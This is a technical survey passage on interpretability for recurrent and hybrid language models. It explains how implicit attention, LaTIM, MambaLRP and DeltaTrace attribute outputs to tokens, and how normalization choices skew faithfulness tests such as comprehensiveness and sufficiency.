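The weight of token j now depends on the keys of all the tokens after it, up to position i. Suppose there is no decay, $\beta$ is always 1, and two tokens have the keys (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Before writing the second value, the layer looks up the second key and finds 0.6 times the first value, because the two keys overlap. It then stores $v_2 - 0.6v_1$ under the second key. A query of (0, 1) has a dot product of 0.8 with that key, so the output is $0.8v_2 - 0.48v_1$. The first token gets a weight of −0.48 even though its key has a dot product of 0 with the query.

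An analyst could also treat $v_2 - 0.6v_1$ as a single vector that belongs to the second token. The weights would then be 0 and 0.8, and the sum would still be exact. To train such layers efficiently, software processes the text in chunks, and within each chunk it multiplies a matrix of decayed query-key matches by corrected values like this one. Anyone who took the matrix from that code would miss the first token's contribution.

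*Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* (Raschka, 2026) describes Kimi K3 as essentially a scaled-up version of an earlier Kimi model, from 48 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. K3's recurrent layer, Kimi Delta Attention, gives each key coordinate its own decay. The layer applies this decay before the erasing step, as *SWGDN* (2026) describes, so $G_u$ becomes $(I-\beta_u k_u k_u^\top)D_u$, where $D_u$ is a diagonal matrix of decays. The order matters because decaying coordinates at different rates can change what the erasing step removes.

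Hatamizadeh and colleagues propose Gated DeltaNet-2, which uses separate gates for erasing and writing. The write gate scales each coordinate of the value vector by a different amount. If the analyst counts this gate as part of the value vector, each head still has one attention-like matrix, but otherwise each value coordinate needs its own.

### Signs, totals and the number of matrices

Unlike attention weights, the implicit attention weights of most recurrent layers can be negative and have no fixed row total. In the Gated DeltaNet example, the row (−0.48, 0.8) sums to 0.32, and dividing by that sum would turn it into (−1.5, 2.5). A recurrent layer can also write almost nothing at a position by keeping all its weights small, without needing an attention sink.

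Because the entries have no fixed total, their scale is also partly arbitrary. If a basic recurrent layer had queries twice as large and an output matrix half as large, it would compute the same result, but every entry in its attention-like matrix would double. Comparing raw entries between layers can therefore be misleading. The scale also affects attention rollout, because Ali and colleagues add the identity matrix to a layer's average matrix without rescaling either one. Doubling the entries would therefore reduce the relative weight of the residual connection.

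Early versions of RWKV are an exception. *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (Zimerman, Ali and Wolf, 2024) analyzes a version that divides positive weights by their total, so they sum to one in each channel. The model then multiplies the weighted sum by a gate between 0 and 1. If the matrix includes the gate, each row sums to the gate's value, and rescaling the row to sum to one would discard that value. RWKV-6 no longer divides by the total.

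Mamba also produces far more matrices than a transformer. A small image model built from Mamba layers has 384 channels in each layer, while a comparable transformer has 3 attention heads. That is 128 times as many matrices, and Ali and colleagues count each state coordinate separately, which gives a much larger number. But the matrices aren't independent, because all the channels in a layer share the same queries and keys and differ only in a scaling factor and in their decays. Ali and colleagues average the matrices over channels with their signs intact, so weights of 0.5 and −0.5 average to zero.

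Ali and colleagues also found that heat maps from a Mamba language model and a transformer of similar size looked alike, but the maps were normalized differently. The transformer's rows had gone through softmax, while the researchers took the absolute values of the Mamba entries and rescaled them so that the smallest became 0 and the largest became 1. The smallest absolute value in a left-to-right model is already zero, so this rescaling just divides every entry by the largest, which makes a nearly inactive matrix look as bright as an active one. The researchers acknowledge that some columns that look active in the maps have little activity in practice.

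### How much of the layer the matrix covers

The recurrence is only one part of a Mamba layer. Before the recurrence, a short convolution mixes each token with the few tokens before it, and an activation function transforms the result. After the recurrence, the layer multiplies each channel by a gate computed from the current token. Ali and colleagues unroll only the recurrence, so column j of their matrix describes the vector at position j after the convolution, which already includes information from the few tokens before j.

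Zimerman and colleagues include these other steps by writing each one as a matrix:

$$H = W A Z M$$

Here M is the convolution, A is the implicit attention from the recurrence, and Z and W are diagonal matrices that hold the activation function and the gate fixed at the values they took on the given text. For Mamba-2, Zimerman and colleagues add another diagonal matrix for a form of layer normalization that follows the gate. They leave out biases, as well as the layer's input and output matrices, since these combine channels but not tokens.

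The convolution can change which token ranks first. In the scalar example, the last row was 0.4, 0.8 and 1. If a convolution first averages each input with the one before it (counting the input before the first as zero), the row becomes 0.6, 0.9 and 0.5. The third token drops from first to last, and the second now ranks first.

In each channel, the gate multiplies a row by one number, so a positive gate keeps the order of the tokens within that channel but can change their order after averaging over channels. Suppose two tokens have weights of 0.8 and 0.2 in one channel and 0.3 and 0.7 in another. Their ungated averages are 0.55 and 0.45. If the first channel's gate is 0.1 and the second's is 1, the averages become 0.19 and 0.36, and the second token ranks higher.

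### Tests of narrower and fuller matrices

In 2024, Zimerman and colleagues compared their fuller matrices with the narrower ones from Ali and colleagues. They first used an image classifier built from Mamba layers, where patches of the image play the role of tokens. They masked between 10% and 90% of the pixels and averaged the classifier's accuracy over that range. Lower accuracy is better when the highest-ranked pixels go first, and higher accuracy is better when the lowest-ranked ones do. They tried both matrices with three ways of combining layers:

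| Method | Highest-ranked first, narrower | Highest-ranked first, fuller | Lowest-ranked first, narrower | Lowest-ranked first, fuller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over layers | 17.3 | 13.3 | 34.0 | 47.7 |
| Rollout | 18.8 | 12.8 | 41.9 | 50.0 |
| Rollout with gradients | 16.6 | 11.4 | 39.6 | 51.3 |

The fuller matrices did much better in all six comparisons. They also beat the corresponding methods on a transformer, but that comparison means little because blacking out patches can affect two models differently. Ali and colleagues had warned against using such tests to decide which model is easier to explain.

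The results for language models point the same way. Zimerman and colleagues tested Mamba models with 1.3 and 2.8 billion parameters on science questions. When they added the highest-ranked words first, the scores rose from 0.915 to 0.934 and from 0.918 to 0.939. When they removed the lowest-ranked words first, the error fell from 1.765 to 1.588 and from 1.239 to 1.082. These changes are improvements if good rankings restore the prediction quickly and preserve it for longer, which is the interpretation in the paper's text. The table's caption gives the opposite directions, probably by mistake.

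A segmentation test scored the overlap between the image maps and the object outlines on a scale from 0 to 100. The fuller matrices raised the score from 45.1 to 47.3 for the average over layers, from 51.5 to 58.5 for rollout, and from 54.2 to 62.5 for rollout with gradients. The test measures plausibility, since a classifier may also rely on the background.

Zimerman and colleagues used the same segmentation test to find out which parts of the layer mattered:

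| What the matrix includes | Overlap with object outlines |
|---|---|
| Everything | 62.5 |
| Everything except the activation function | 62.4 |
| Everything except the gate | 55.8 |
| Recurrence only | 53.2 |
| Everything except the convolution | 50.6 |

Adding the gate and activation function to the bare recurrence made the maps worse, and the large gain came only when the convolution was also included. Similarly, in *GlobEnc*, including BERT's layer normalizations helped only when both were included. Covering more of a layer therefore doesn't necessarily improve a matrix unless it includes the parts that work together.

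The convolution's large effect may also be partly due to the test. Zimerman and colleagues observed that the convolution smooths the maps, and a smooth map can fill an object's outline better even if it is no more faithful. The evidence for the gate is stronger, because including it also consistently improved results in tests that added or removed words in film reviews. None of these experiments covered Gated DeltaNet or Kimi Delta Attention, so they don't show how well implicit attention works when a layer can erase information stored from earlier tokens.

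## Scoring tokens in recurrent and hybrid models

Because the implicit attention of a recurrent layer can contain negative weights, anyone who ranks tokens with it has to decide what to do about the signs. Suppose a row contains the scores 0.6, −0.9, 0.2 and 0.3:

| Treatment | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 0.6 | −0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Clip negatives, then set the total to one | 0.55 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
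| Take absolute values, then set the total to one | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Divide by the signed sum | 3 | −4.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

Token 2 ranks last after clipping and first after taking absolute values. Dividing by the signed sum leaves it last but makes it look strongly opposed to the output, mainly because the sum is only 0.2. Clipping loses information in a way that is harder to notice, since the row would look the same if token 2 had scored 0.

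### Clipped scores in a study of code generation

In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code*, Jacopin (2026) used clipping to compare a recurrent model, RWKV-6, with six transformers. Jacopin wanted to know why coding models often handle a test better when it sits inside the function it checks, as in Python's doctests, than when it sits in a separate block, as in Rust. The comparison measured how much of the attention at a test's opening marker goes to the function's name and parameters. For the transformers, Jacopin used ordinary attention weights. For RWKV-6, Jacopin unrolled the recurrence, set negative scores to zero and divided each row by its total.

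In the RWKV-6 layer with the largest effect, the function's tokens got 6.43% of the row in Python and 2.17% in Rust, a ratio of 2.96. Four transformers had ratios between 2.78 and 4.35, and the other two showed no significant difference.

Each entry in a clipped row is a share of the positive scores only, even though the row looks like attention weights. If a function token scores 0.1 and the other scores in its row are 0.3 and −0.6, its share is 25% after clipping and 10% with absolute values. The ratio of 2.96 could therefore change with absolute values if rows in one language contain more negative weight than rows in the other. The derivation also omits the learned factor that RWKV-6 applies to the current token's key, which could change every share in a row. Because RWKV-6 multiplies its scores by a decay at every step, a marker close to the function tends to score higher regardless of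 their content.

Jacopin also ran a test that doesn't depend on clipping, by stopping the marker from writing to the model's state. The model's predictions moved about twice as far in Python as in Rust, though the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.060). This is evidence that the marker matters more in Python, but it doesn't test the clipped attention scores, which measure what the marker gets from the function. The intervention instead removes what later tokens get from the marker.

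### Building one vector per token

Pitorro and Treviso (2025), in *LATIM*, postpone the question of signs. Their method, LaTIM, builds one vector per token, as norm-based attribution does for attention, and only then reduces each vector to a number. It also avoids averaging signed weights over hundreds of channels, because the layer's output matrix combines the channels. For the original version of Mamba (Mamba-1), the steps are:

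1. Split the result of the layer's short convolution at each position into one piece for each token that went into it.
2. Apply the activation function, SiLU, to each piece separately.
3. Multiply each piece by the implicit attention from its position to position i, and add up the pieces that came from token j.
4. Multiply the sum by the gate at position i, held fixed, and then by the output matrix.

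If $p_{j,k}$ is token j's piece of the convolution's result k positions later, the vector is

$$T_{ij} = W_O^\top\Big(z_i \odot \sum_k M_{i,j+k}\,\mathrm{SiLU}(p_{j,k})\Big),$$

where $M$ is the implicit attention, including a direct connection at the current position, and $z_i$ is the gate. Mamba-2 adds a form of layer normalization after the gate, and LaTIM holds its scale fixed.

Step 2 is an approximation. SiLU multiplies a number by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the number, so applying it to each part of a sum and adding the results differs from applying it to the whole sum. Suppose two tokens contribute 2 and −1 to one coordinate. The layer computes SiLU(1), which is 0.73, while LaTIM computes SiLU(2) + SiLU(−1), which is 1.76 − 0.27 = 1.49. Pitorro and Treviso also tried replacing SiLU with Taylor expansions around zero, but the errors were larger.

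They write that an exact version requires retraining the model without SiLU. This is true only if each token's piece must depend on that token alone. One could instead multiply both contributions by 0.73, the factor that SiLU applied to their sum. This gives 1.46 and −0.73, which add up to the correct total, but each token's piece then depends partly on its neighbors. DecompX handles activation functions this way, and Zimerman and colleagues also hold Mamba's activation fixed.

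Pitorro and Treviso first tested LaTIM on small models they had trained to copy a string of 50 tokens. When a model writes a copied token, it should draw on the original token or one next to it. The table shows how well each method ranked these expected pairs above the others. Average precision is higher when the expected pairs are near the top of the ranking, and the area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen expected pair ranks above a randomly chosen pair from the rest.

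| Method | Area, Mamba-1 | Average precision, Mamba-1 | Area, Mamba-2 | Average precision, Mamba-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit attention | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| LaTIM, length | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| LaTIM, ALTI | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| MambaLRP | 0.40 | 0.22 | – | – |

LaTIM's vectors clearly improve on implicit attention, but the best way to score them depends on the model. ALTI, which scores a vector by its closeness to the output, had higher average precision than vector length in Mamba-1 (0.47 against 0.41) but much lower in Mamba-2 (0.71 against 0.86). The paper calls this a faithfulness test, and the task limits where the copied information can come from. However, the researchers counted neighboring tokens as correct because their heat maps showed the models using a shifted pattern, so the methods being tested partly determined which answers counted as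 correct.

The second test was word alignment in translation, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match with the reference. These are the results for German sentences that people had aligned with their English translations:

| Method | Mamba-1, 130M | Mamba-1, 370M | Mamba-2, 130M | Mamba-2, 370M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit attention, best layer | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| LaTIM, length, best layer | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
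| LaTIM, ALTI, best layer | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| LaTIM, effect on the word's logit, all layers | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| MambaLRP, all layers | 0.50 | 0.47 | – | – |

With two further datasets included, length beat ALTI in 10 of 12 comparisons, and both exceptions were for the larger Mamba-2 model. In the transformer that Ferrando and colleagues studied, a score based on distance from the output aligned words slightly better than length did, so a preference for one of these scores doesn't carry over from transformers to Mamba. LaTIM's approximation may affect ALTI more because ALTI compares each token's vector with the layer's output, while length ignores the output. ALTI also gives zero to any token whose removal would lengthen the output vector, even if that token supplied the right word.

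MambaLRP had a lower error than the all-layer version of LaTIM in all six comparisons. The best-layer scores have an advantage over both because choosing the best layer requires the reference alignments. In the two further datasets, an alignment program rather than people produced those references.

To find out how much the SiLU approximation matters, Pitorro and Treviso gave the larger Mamba-2 model more training while gradually replacing SiLU or removing it. The last three columns give the average difference between a layer's real output and the sum of LaTIM's vectors in three groups of layers:

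| Activation | Alignment error | Translation quality | Layers 1–16 | Layers 17–32 | Layers 33–48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU | 0.47 | 83.4 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| SiLU, with extra training | 0.46 | 83.6 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| ReLU | 0.51 | 82.8 | 0.35 | 0.83 | 1.07 |
| None | 0.46 | 83.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without an activation function, LaTIM is exact and the model translates about as well as before. But LaTIM's alignment error is the same on this model as on the one with SiLU and extra training, so the approximation probably doesn't limit LaTIM on this task. The paper doesn't divide the errors by the size of the output, so they may also grow with depth simply because later layers produce longer vectors.

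### Tracing relevance back through the whole model

LaTIM describes one layer at a time unless the analyst combines layers afterward. *MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) starts from the model's final score and works backward. It uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the score among the inputs of each operation in turn and requires the total to stay the same at every step.

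The simplest version multiplies each input by its gradient, and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that this changes the total in three parts of a Mamba layer. They fixed SiLU by holding its factor constant, as described above, and the recurrence by holding the decays, keys and queries constant. The gate needs a different rule because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, and gradient times input counts such a product twice, as in the earlier example of $x^2$. MambaLRP removes the doubling by holding half of the product constant. If one token alone determined the gate and another alone determined the other factor, each would get half the credit, whereas Golden's reconstruction would give all of it to the second token.

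The researchers tested these rules by deleting inputs in order of relevance, once from the least relevant and once from the most relevant, and comparing the model's output scores. A larger difference means a better ranking:

| Version | Sentiment | Images |
|---|---|---|
| All three rules | 1.978 | 4.715 |
| Without the SiLU rule | 1.943 | 4.618 |
| Without the gate rule | 1.721 | 4.022 |
| Without the recurrence rule | 0.577 | 0.144 |

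Freezing the recurrence's parameters made by far the largest difference. This means that gradient times input poorly measures the influence tokens have through the decays, not that they have no such influence.

MambaLRP beat the other methods in every comparison. On sentiment with a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba model, for example, it scored 1.157, while Ali and colleagues' two implicit-attention methods scored 0.452 and 0.341. As with DecompX, part of the gap may come from the signs of the scores. The implicit-attention maps have no negative scores, so they can't put words that oppose the predicted class first when words are deleted from least to most relevant. Deleting those words first would raise the output score and improve the result.

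This record is hard to reconcile with MambaLRP's result on copying, where its area of 0.40 is worse than the 0.5 expected from random scores. The copying test looked for a pattern in a particular layer, whereas MambaLRP follows the final prediction through every layer. Pitorro and Treviso ran no deletion tests, so the two papers don't establish which method is more faithful.

### Dividing a measured change between two runs

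The methods so far explain a single run and mostly hold the recurrence's parameters fixed. DeltaTrace, the method of Liang and colleagues, compares two runs and lets everything change. One run uses the original prompt. In the other, an end-of-text token replaces every prompt token that the analyst wants to explain. Both runs score the same stored response y, and the quantity to divide is the change in its log-probability:

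$$\Delta F = \log p(y \mid \text{original prompt}) - \log p(y \mid \text{masked prompt})$$

DeltaTrace works backward through the model like a gradient method, but it replaces each gradient with the average slope between the two runs. For example, if an operation squares its input and the input goes from 1 in the masked run to 3 in the original, the output rises by 8. The gradient at 3 is 6, which would predict a rise of 12. The average slope is 4, which gives the correct rise of 8. When two factors of a product both change, the method splits their joint effect equally, which is one of several possible conventions. The tokens' signed scores therefore add up to the measured $\Delta F$.

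Because attention weights can change between the runs, a token can get credit for directing a head's attention to another token. In the earlier example about tea and coffee, the second "Ben" could get credit for making the head attend to "coffee". A reconstruction with frozen attention weights would miss this effect.

In Gated DeltaNet, the value, key, query, decay and write gate can all change at once. Liang and colleagues break down the change in two opposite orders, covering the whole sequence each time, and average the results. The average still adds up correctly, but it doesn't treat all the factors alike. Take a single read from the state, reduced to the product of a value, a key and a query, and suppose each goes from 1 to 2, so the product rises by 7:

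| Rule | Value | Key | Query |
|---|---|---|---|
| One order | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| The opposite order | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Average of the two, as in DeltaTrace | 2.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Average of all six orders | 2.33 | 2.33 | 2.33 |

If each factor went from 0 to 1 instead, the value and query would get half the credit each and the key would get none.

Liang and colleagues tested DeltaTrace on 1,243 examples from 13 retrieval and reasoning tasks. They used Qwen3-8B, a transformer, and Qwen3.5-9B, a hybrid of attention and Gated DeltaNet layers. The main rival was FlashTrace, which follows importance through the tokens of a generated answer. In the deletion test, they masked prompt tokens from the highest-ranked down and recorded how fast the response's log-probability fell. Lower scores are better:

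| Task | FlashTrace, Qwen3-8B | DeltaTrace, Qwen3-8B | FlashTrace, Qwen3.5-9B | DeltaTrace, Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the values of 2 keys | 0.068 | 0.072 | 0.098 | 0.100 |
| Find the values of 4 keys | 0.113 | 0.145 | 0.141 | 0.158 |
| Find the values of 8 keys | 0.352 | 0.429 | 0.370 | 0.403 |
| Follow a variable through 10 assignments | 0.143 | 0.140 | 0.154 | 0.156 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.349 | 0.232 | 0.378 | 0.264 |
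| HotpotQA (combining facts) | 0.033 | 0.028 | 0.215 | 0.147 |

On Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace had the lowest (best) score of seven methods on 10 of the 13 tasks. On the hybrid model, it beat FlashTrace, the only other method tested, on 9 of the 13. On both models, DeltaTrace lost all three tasks with several keys. With eight keys, two other methods also beat it on Qwen3-8B.

The losses are odd because DeltaTrace found more of the relevant sentences on those same tasks. With eight keys on Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace's top 10% of tokens covered 13.6% of the annotated evidence, while FlashTrace's covered 7.7%. DeltaTrace may lose because its scores divide up the effect of masking everything at once, whereas the deletion test uses many partly masked prompts that neither of DeltaTrace's runs includes. In general, though, the test suits DeltaTrace well, since both the test and DeltaTrace's reference run mask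 tokens with the end-of-text token.

On the hybrid model, DeltaTrace selected all the supporting facts in 95.8% of the HotpotQA examples, compared with 58.3% for FlashTrace. These results cover the whole model, so they don't show how much the rule for Gated DeltaNet contributed.

DeltaTrace keeps negative scores for the deletion test but clips them to zero for the other tests. One of these tests, MAS, compares the share of the response's score that remains after each deletion with the share of attribution that remains, and signed totals don't work for this. In the row from the start of this section, deleting token 1 would leave −0.4 of an original 0.2, or −200%. After clipping, 45% remains. But the clipped scores no longer add up to the measured change, and the method's main attraction was that its scores did. The HotpotQA test ranks sentences by their positive scores only, so a sentence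 whose tokens contribute 3 and −2.9 would rank above one that contributes 1, even though its net effect is a tenth as large.

### Whether Mamba favors recent tokens

A common conclusion about Mamba is that it favors recent text and forgets earlier text. In *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025) measure a token's influence on a later output through one layer as the absolute value of the output's derivative with respect to that token. They prove that this influence has an upper limit that shrinks exponentially with the distance between the token and the output, whatever the layer has learned.

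The proof doesn't establish how fast the limit shrinks, because that depends on the slowest decay in the layer. If the largest decay factor is 0.9, the product of 100 decays is at most 0.00003, but if it is 0.9999, the product can be as high as 0.99. The measurements are therefore more informative than the theorem. In Mamba models of several sizes, influence fell steadily with distance on a logarithmic scale. The theorem assumes that the coordinates of the state never mix, so it doesn't cover Gated DeltaNet.

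Implicit attention gives similar results unless its formula is changed. In *LAMB*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that it was heavily weighted toward the last tokens of a 2,048-token prompt. When they replaced the product of decays between two tokens with a constant, most of this bias disappeared, so the decays evidently contributed much more to it than the match between queries and keys did. The altered score no longer describes what the layer computes, since the layer does apply the decays, but it is useful for finding early tokens that would be relevant if the model still retained them. When Ye and colleagues used a refined version to choose which tokens may update the slowest-decaying channels, a Mamba-2 model's average accuracy on a set of tasks with 16,000-token texts rose from 0.3% to 34.0%.

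Averaging over channels can also exaggerate the preference for recent tokens. Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, gave Falcon Mamba 7B lists of facts such as "Mike likes Sara" and asked for one of them. The model recalled facts at the beginning and end better than those in the middle. A small set of channels with very slow decay supported recall of the first fact. Setting their decays to zero while the model read that fact greatly reduced its recall, but doing the same to randomly chosen channels had little effect. If one channel in a hundred keeps a weight of 1 on the first token and the rest have a weight of 0, the average is only 0.01, even though that one channel may be enough for the model to answer correctly.

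Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used MambaLRP, which measures relevance across the whole model, to find the ten most relevant tokens behind each word that a small Mamba model generated from texts of up to 8,192 tokens. Many were among the last few tokens, but others came from all over the text. Later layers can pass on information that an earlier layer has already moved forward, so distant tokens can affect the output even if influence declines rapidly with distance in every layer. Giving nearby words somewhat more weight is not a defect, since they are usually the best clues to the next word.

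Mamba models also vary in whether they retrieve earlier or later information better. Wang and colleagues hid a statement in a long document and found that a 7-billion-parameter Mamba model retrieved it more reliably near the end, while a transformer did about equally well everywhere. But when Pitorro and Treviso put two numbers with different keys in a text and asked Mamba-2 for one of them, all four model sizes did better on the number that came first. The largest, with 1.4 billion parameters, was right 81.7% of the time when the requested number came first and 43.6% when it came second. LaTIM's length-based scores also favored the first key. In a word-counting task, they were higher for the first few occurrences of a repeated word than for later ones. Ye and colleagues saw the opposite pattern in implicit attention, though the texts and model sizes differed.

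Other recurrent networks can also favor early items. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) describes one that learned to recall lists in any order and recalled the first items almost perfectly.

Wang and colleagues also added noise to images that their models read pixel by pixel. Noise in the last 32 of 1,024 pixels cut Mamba's accuracy from 67.4% to 12.6%, while noise in the first 32 cut it only to 65.8%. The last 32 pixels are the bottom row of the image, which rarely shows much of the object, so losing that row's content can't explain a fall almost to chance. More likely, the noise disrupted the state from which the classifier reads information about the rest of the image. By this measure, recent tokens are very influential because corrupting them can sharply reduce accuracy, even if they supplied little of the information behind the original answer.

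The decays limit memory however one measures influence. When Wang and colleagues fixed one decay per channel at 1 in a two-layer Mamba model, its accuracy at recalling one of 256 stored pairs rose from 36.0% to 56.4%. Support for the broader claim that Mamba's answers depend mainly on recent text varies with the measure. The derivative and implicit attention support it for single layers, but the recall tests show that early tokens can still determine an answer.

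## Testing which attribution is faithful

When two attribution methods disagree, researchers usually remove the tokens each method ranks highest and see which removal changes the model's output more. Most of the evidence for contribution weights, DecompX and DeltaTrace comes from such tests. But every test needs a rule for replacing removed tokens, a scale for the results and a way of averaging them, so normalization affects the tests as well as the attribution scores.

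### Removing and keeping tokens

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of seven annotated text datasets, proposed two measures that are now standard. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the predicted class's probability when one removes the tokens in the explanation. Sufficiency is the drop when one removes everything else. Suppose a classifier gives "a dull and lifeless film" a 0.90 probability of being negative:

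| Explanation | Probability without these words | Comprehensiveness | Probability with only these words | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dull | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.04 |
| dull, lifeless | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| film | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. "Dull" does well on sufficiency but poorly on comprehensiveness, because "lifeless" can support the prediction without it.

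An attribution method ranks words rather than selecting a fixed set, so researchers choose several cutoffs and average the results. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) measures sufficiency by keeping the top 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. DeYoung and colleagues offered their measures as a starting point and said that how best to measure faithfulness was an open question.

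### What takes the place of a removed token

A text with half its words missing is unlike most of a model's training data. If the prediction changes, the missing words may have mattered, or the change may just be due to the unusual input.

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows how far this can distort the results. The researchers added a detector to a classifier so that the classifier could treat texts with words removed differently from whole ones. On a dataset of clinical trial reports, its F1 score stayed at 58.2, but comprehensiveness rose from 0.13 to 0.61 for attention-based explanations and from 0.05 to 0.65 for random ones. Ordinary models don't contain such a detector, but they may also behave differently when words are removed.

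The test result also depends on what replaces the removed input. Researchers can delete a token, put a mask token in its place, or set its vector to zero, as *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) does in tests on Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) compared more than 15 attribution methods on an image classifier and found that their ranking depended heavily on what replaced the deleted pixels.

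They also proved that the best method can depend on how the test perturbs the features, even for a linear model. Suppose the output is $2x_1 + x_2$ and the input is (1, 4). Setting a feature to zero lowers the output by 2 for $x_1$ and by 4 for $x_2$, so the best method is to multiply each input by its gradient, which ranks $x_2$ first. If the test instead adds random noise to a feature, the output changes by twice the noise for $x_1$ and by the noise itself for $x_2$, so the best method is the plain gradient, which ranks $x_1$ first.

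Picard and colleagues also studied insertion tests, which start with every feature replaced and restore the highest-ranked features first. These tests ranked the methods more consistently, but 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data. A method could therefore do well by quickly making the image look normal again. None of the replacements they tried both removed information well and kept the images realistic. With most replacements, the classifier still confidently assigned a class to an image made entirely of replacement values. The experiments covered only image models, so they don't show how large the problem is for text.

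A test can also favor measures that resemble it. The removal tests by Cunningham and Cirone zero the same projected value vectors that go into contribution weights. They don't measure how a token affects the distribution of attention in that layer. This puts attention weights at a disadvantage, since they depend on the keys and contain no information about the values. This bias doesn't explain why contribution weights beat norm-based attribution, which also uses the value vectors.

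*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) separates these effects with two versions of its test. The first recomputes the attention weights after changing the input, and the second keeps the original weights. Reconstructions that freeze attention weights should do relatively better on the second version, but measuring the effect of removing a word from the prompt requires the first.

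A removal test can itself be used as an attribution method, by searching for the token order that scores best on it. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) did this for comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Even the simplest version of the search beat LIME, the best of the standard methods compared, and ran more than ten times faster. These scores alone don't justify using the search in place of other methods, because it also exploits any flaws in how the test replaces removed tokens. Its high scores are evidence of faithfulness only to the extent that the test measures faithfulness.

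### Scales and averages inside the tests

Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, showed that perfectly correct attributions can get different test scores in different models. They used two linear models with four features, all equal to 1, and both models output 1. The correct score for each feature is simply its coefficient. They removed the features one at a time and averaged the total drop after each removal, starting with the highest-ranked feature for comprehensiveness and the lowest-ranked for sufficiency:

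| Coefficients | Drops, highest first | Comprehensiveness | Drops, lowest first | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 0.0, 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 | 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.0, 0.1, 0.3, 1.0 | 0.35 |

The model in the lower row does better on both measures only because it relies mostly on one feature. Edin and colleagues correct for this by finding the lowest and highest scores that any order of removal could produce on a given text, then rescaling them to 0 and 1. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible score was about 0.3 for one RoBERTa model and 0.8 for one BERT model, so an unnormalized score of 0.25 is close to the best possible for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model.

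They applied the correction to twelve models and eight attribution methods, and used Kendall's τ to measure how well the old and new rankings agreed:

| Dataset | Comprehensiveness, models | Comprehensiveness, methods | Sufficiency, models | Sufficiency, methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| Sentences from film reviews | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| Full film reviews | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
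| Sentence implication | 0.71 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| News topics | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

The correction often changed the order of the models a lot but mostly preserved the order of the methods. For a given model and text, it subtracts one number from every method's score and divides the results by another, so it can't reorder the methods on that text. It changes only how much each text counts in the average, just as dividing rows by their totals changes how much each position counts in a column sum. Comparisons of methods within one model are therefore mostly safe. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies that compared unnormalized scores across models, and those may need to be redone.

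Another problem is that standard tests treat all the top tokens alike, even if one scores far higher than the rest. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) instead erases a random share of each token's coordinates in proportion to its score. The paper then measures how often a real attribution does better than random scores on each test. The rate rose from 0.394 to 0.529 for comprehensiveness and from 0.349 to 0.462 for sufficiency. Chance would give 0.5, so even the best of these tests was barely better than chance. Ties may have lowered the rates somewhat, but the results are still poor for tests meant to identify the most faithful method.

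Huang and Chan found that soft tests of this kind also reward methods for giving high scores in general. In the version they examined, a word's score is the probability that the test keeps it. With scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the test keeps an average of 1.8 of the three words. Squaring the scores to 0.81, 0.36 and 0.09 preserves the ranking but lowers that average to 1.26. On film reviews with a Llama model, the test kept an average of 80 words with random scores and about 20 with several gradient methods. Random scores got 0.132 for sufficiency (higher is better in this version), ahead of every real method except Huang and Chan's own Grad-ELLM, which got 0.138 with 62 words kept.

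Huang and Chan fix this by raising each method's scores to a power chosen so that every method keeps the same average share of the text. A power of one half turns 0.81, 0.36 and 0.09 into 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. With this control, random scores came last on average for sufficiency in both models tested. But for comprehensiveness, random scores beat three of the eight real methods on Llama, including raw attention weights. Most methods beat random scores only when the target share was above about half. Huang and Chan couldn't tell whether the models needed the extra context or the methods had put the top words in the wrong order.

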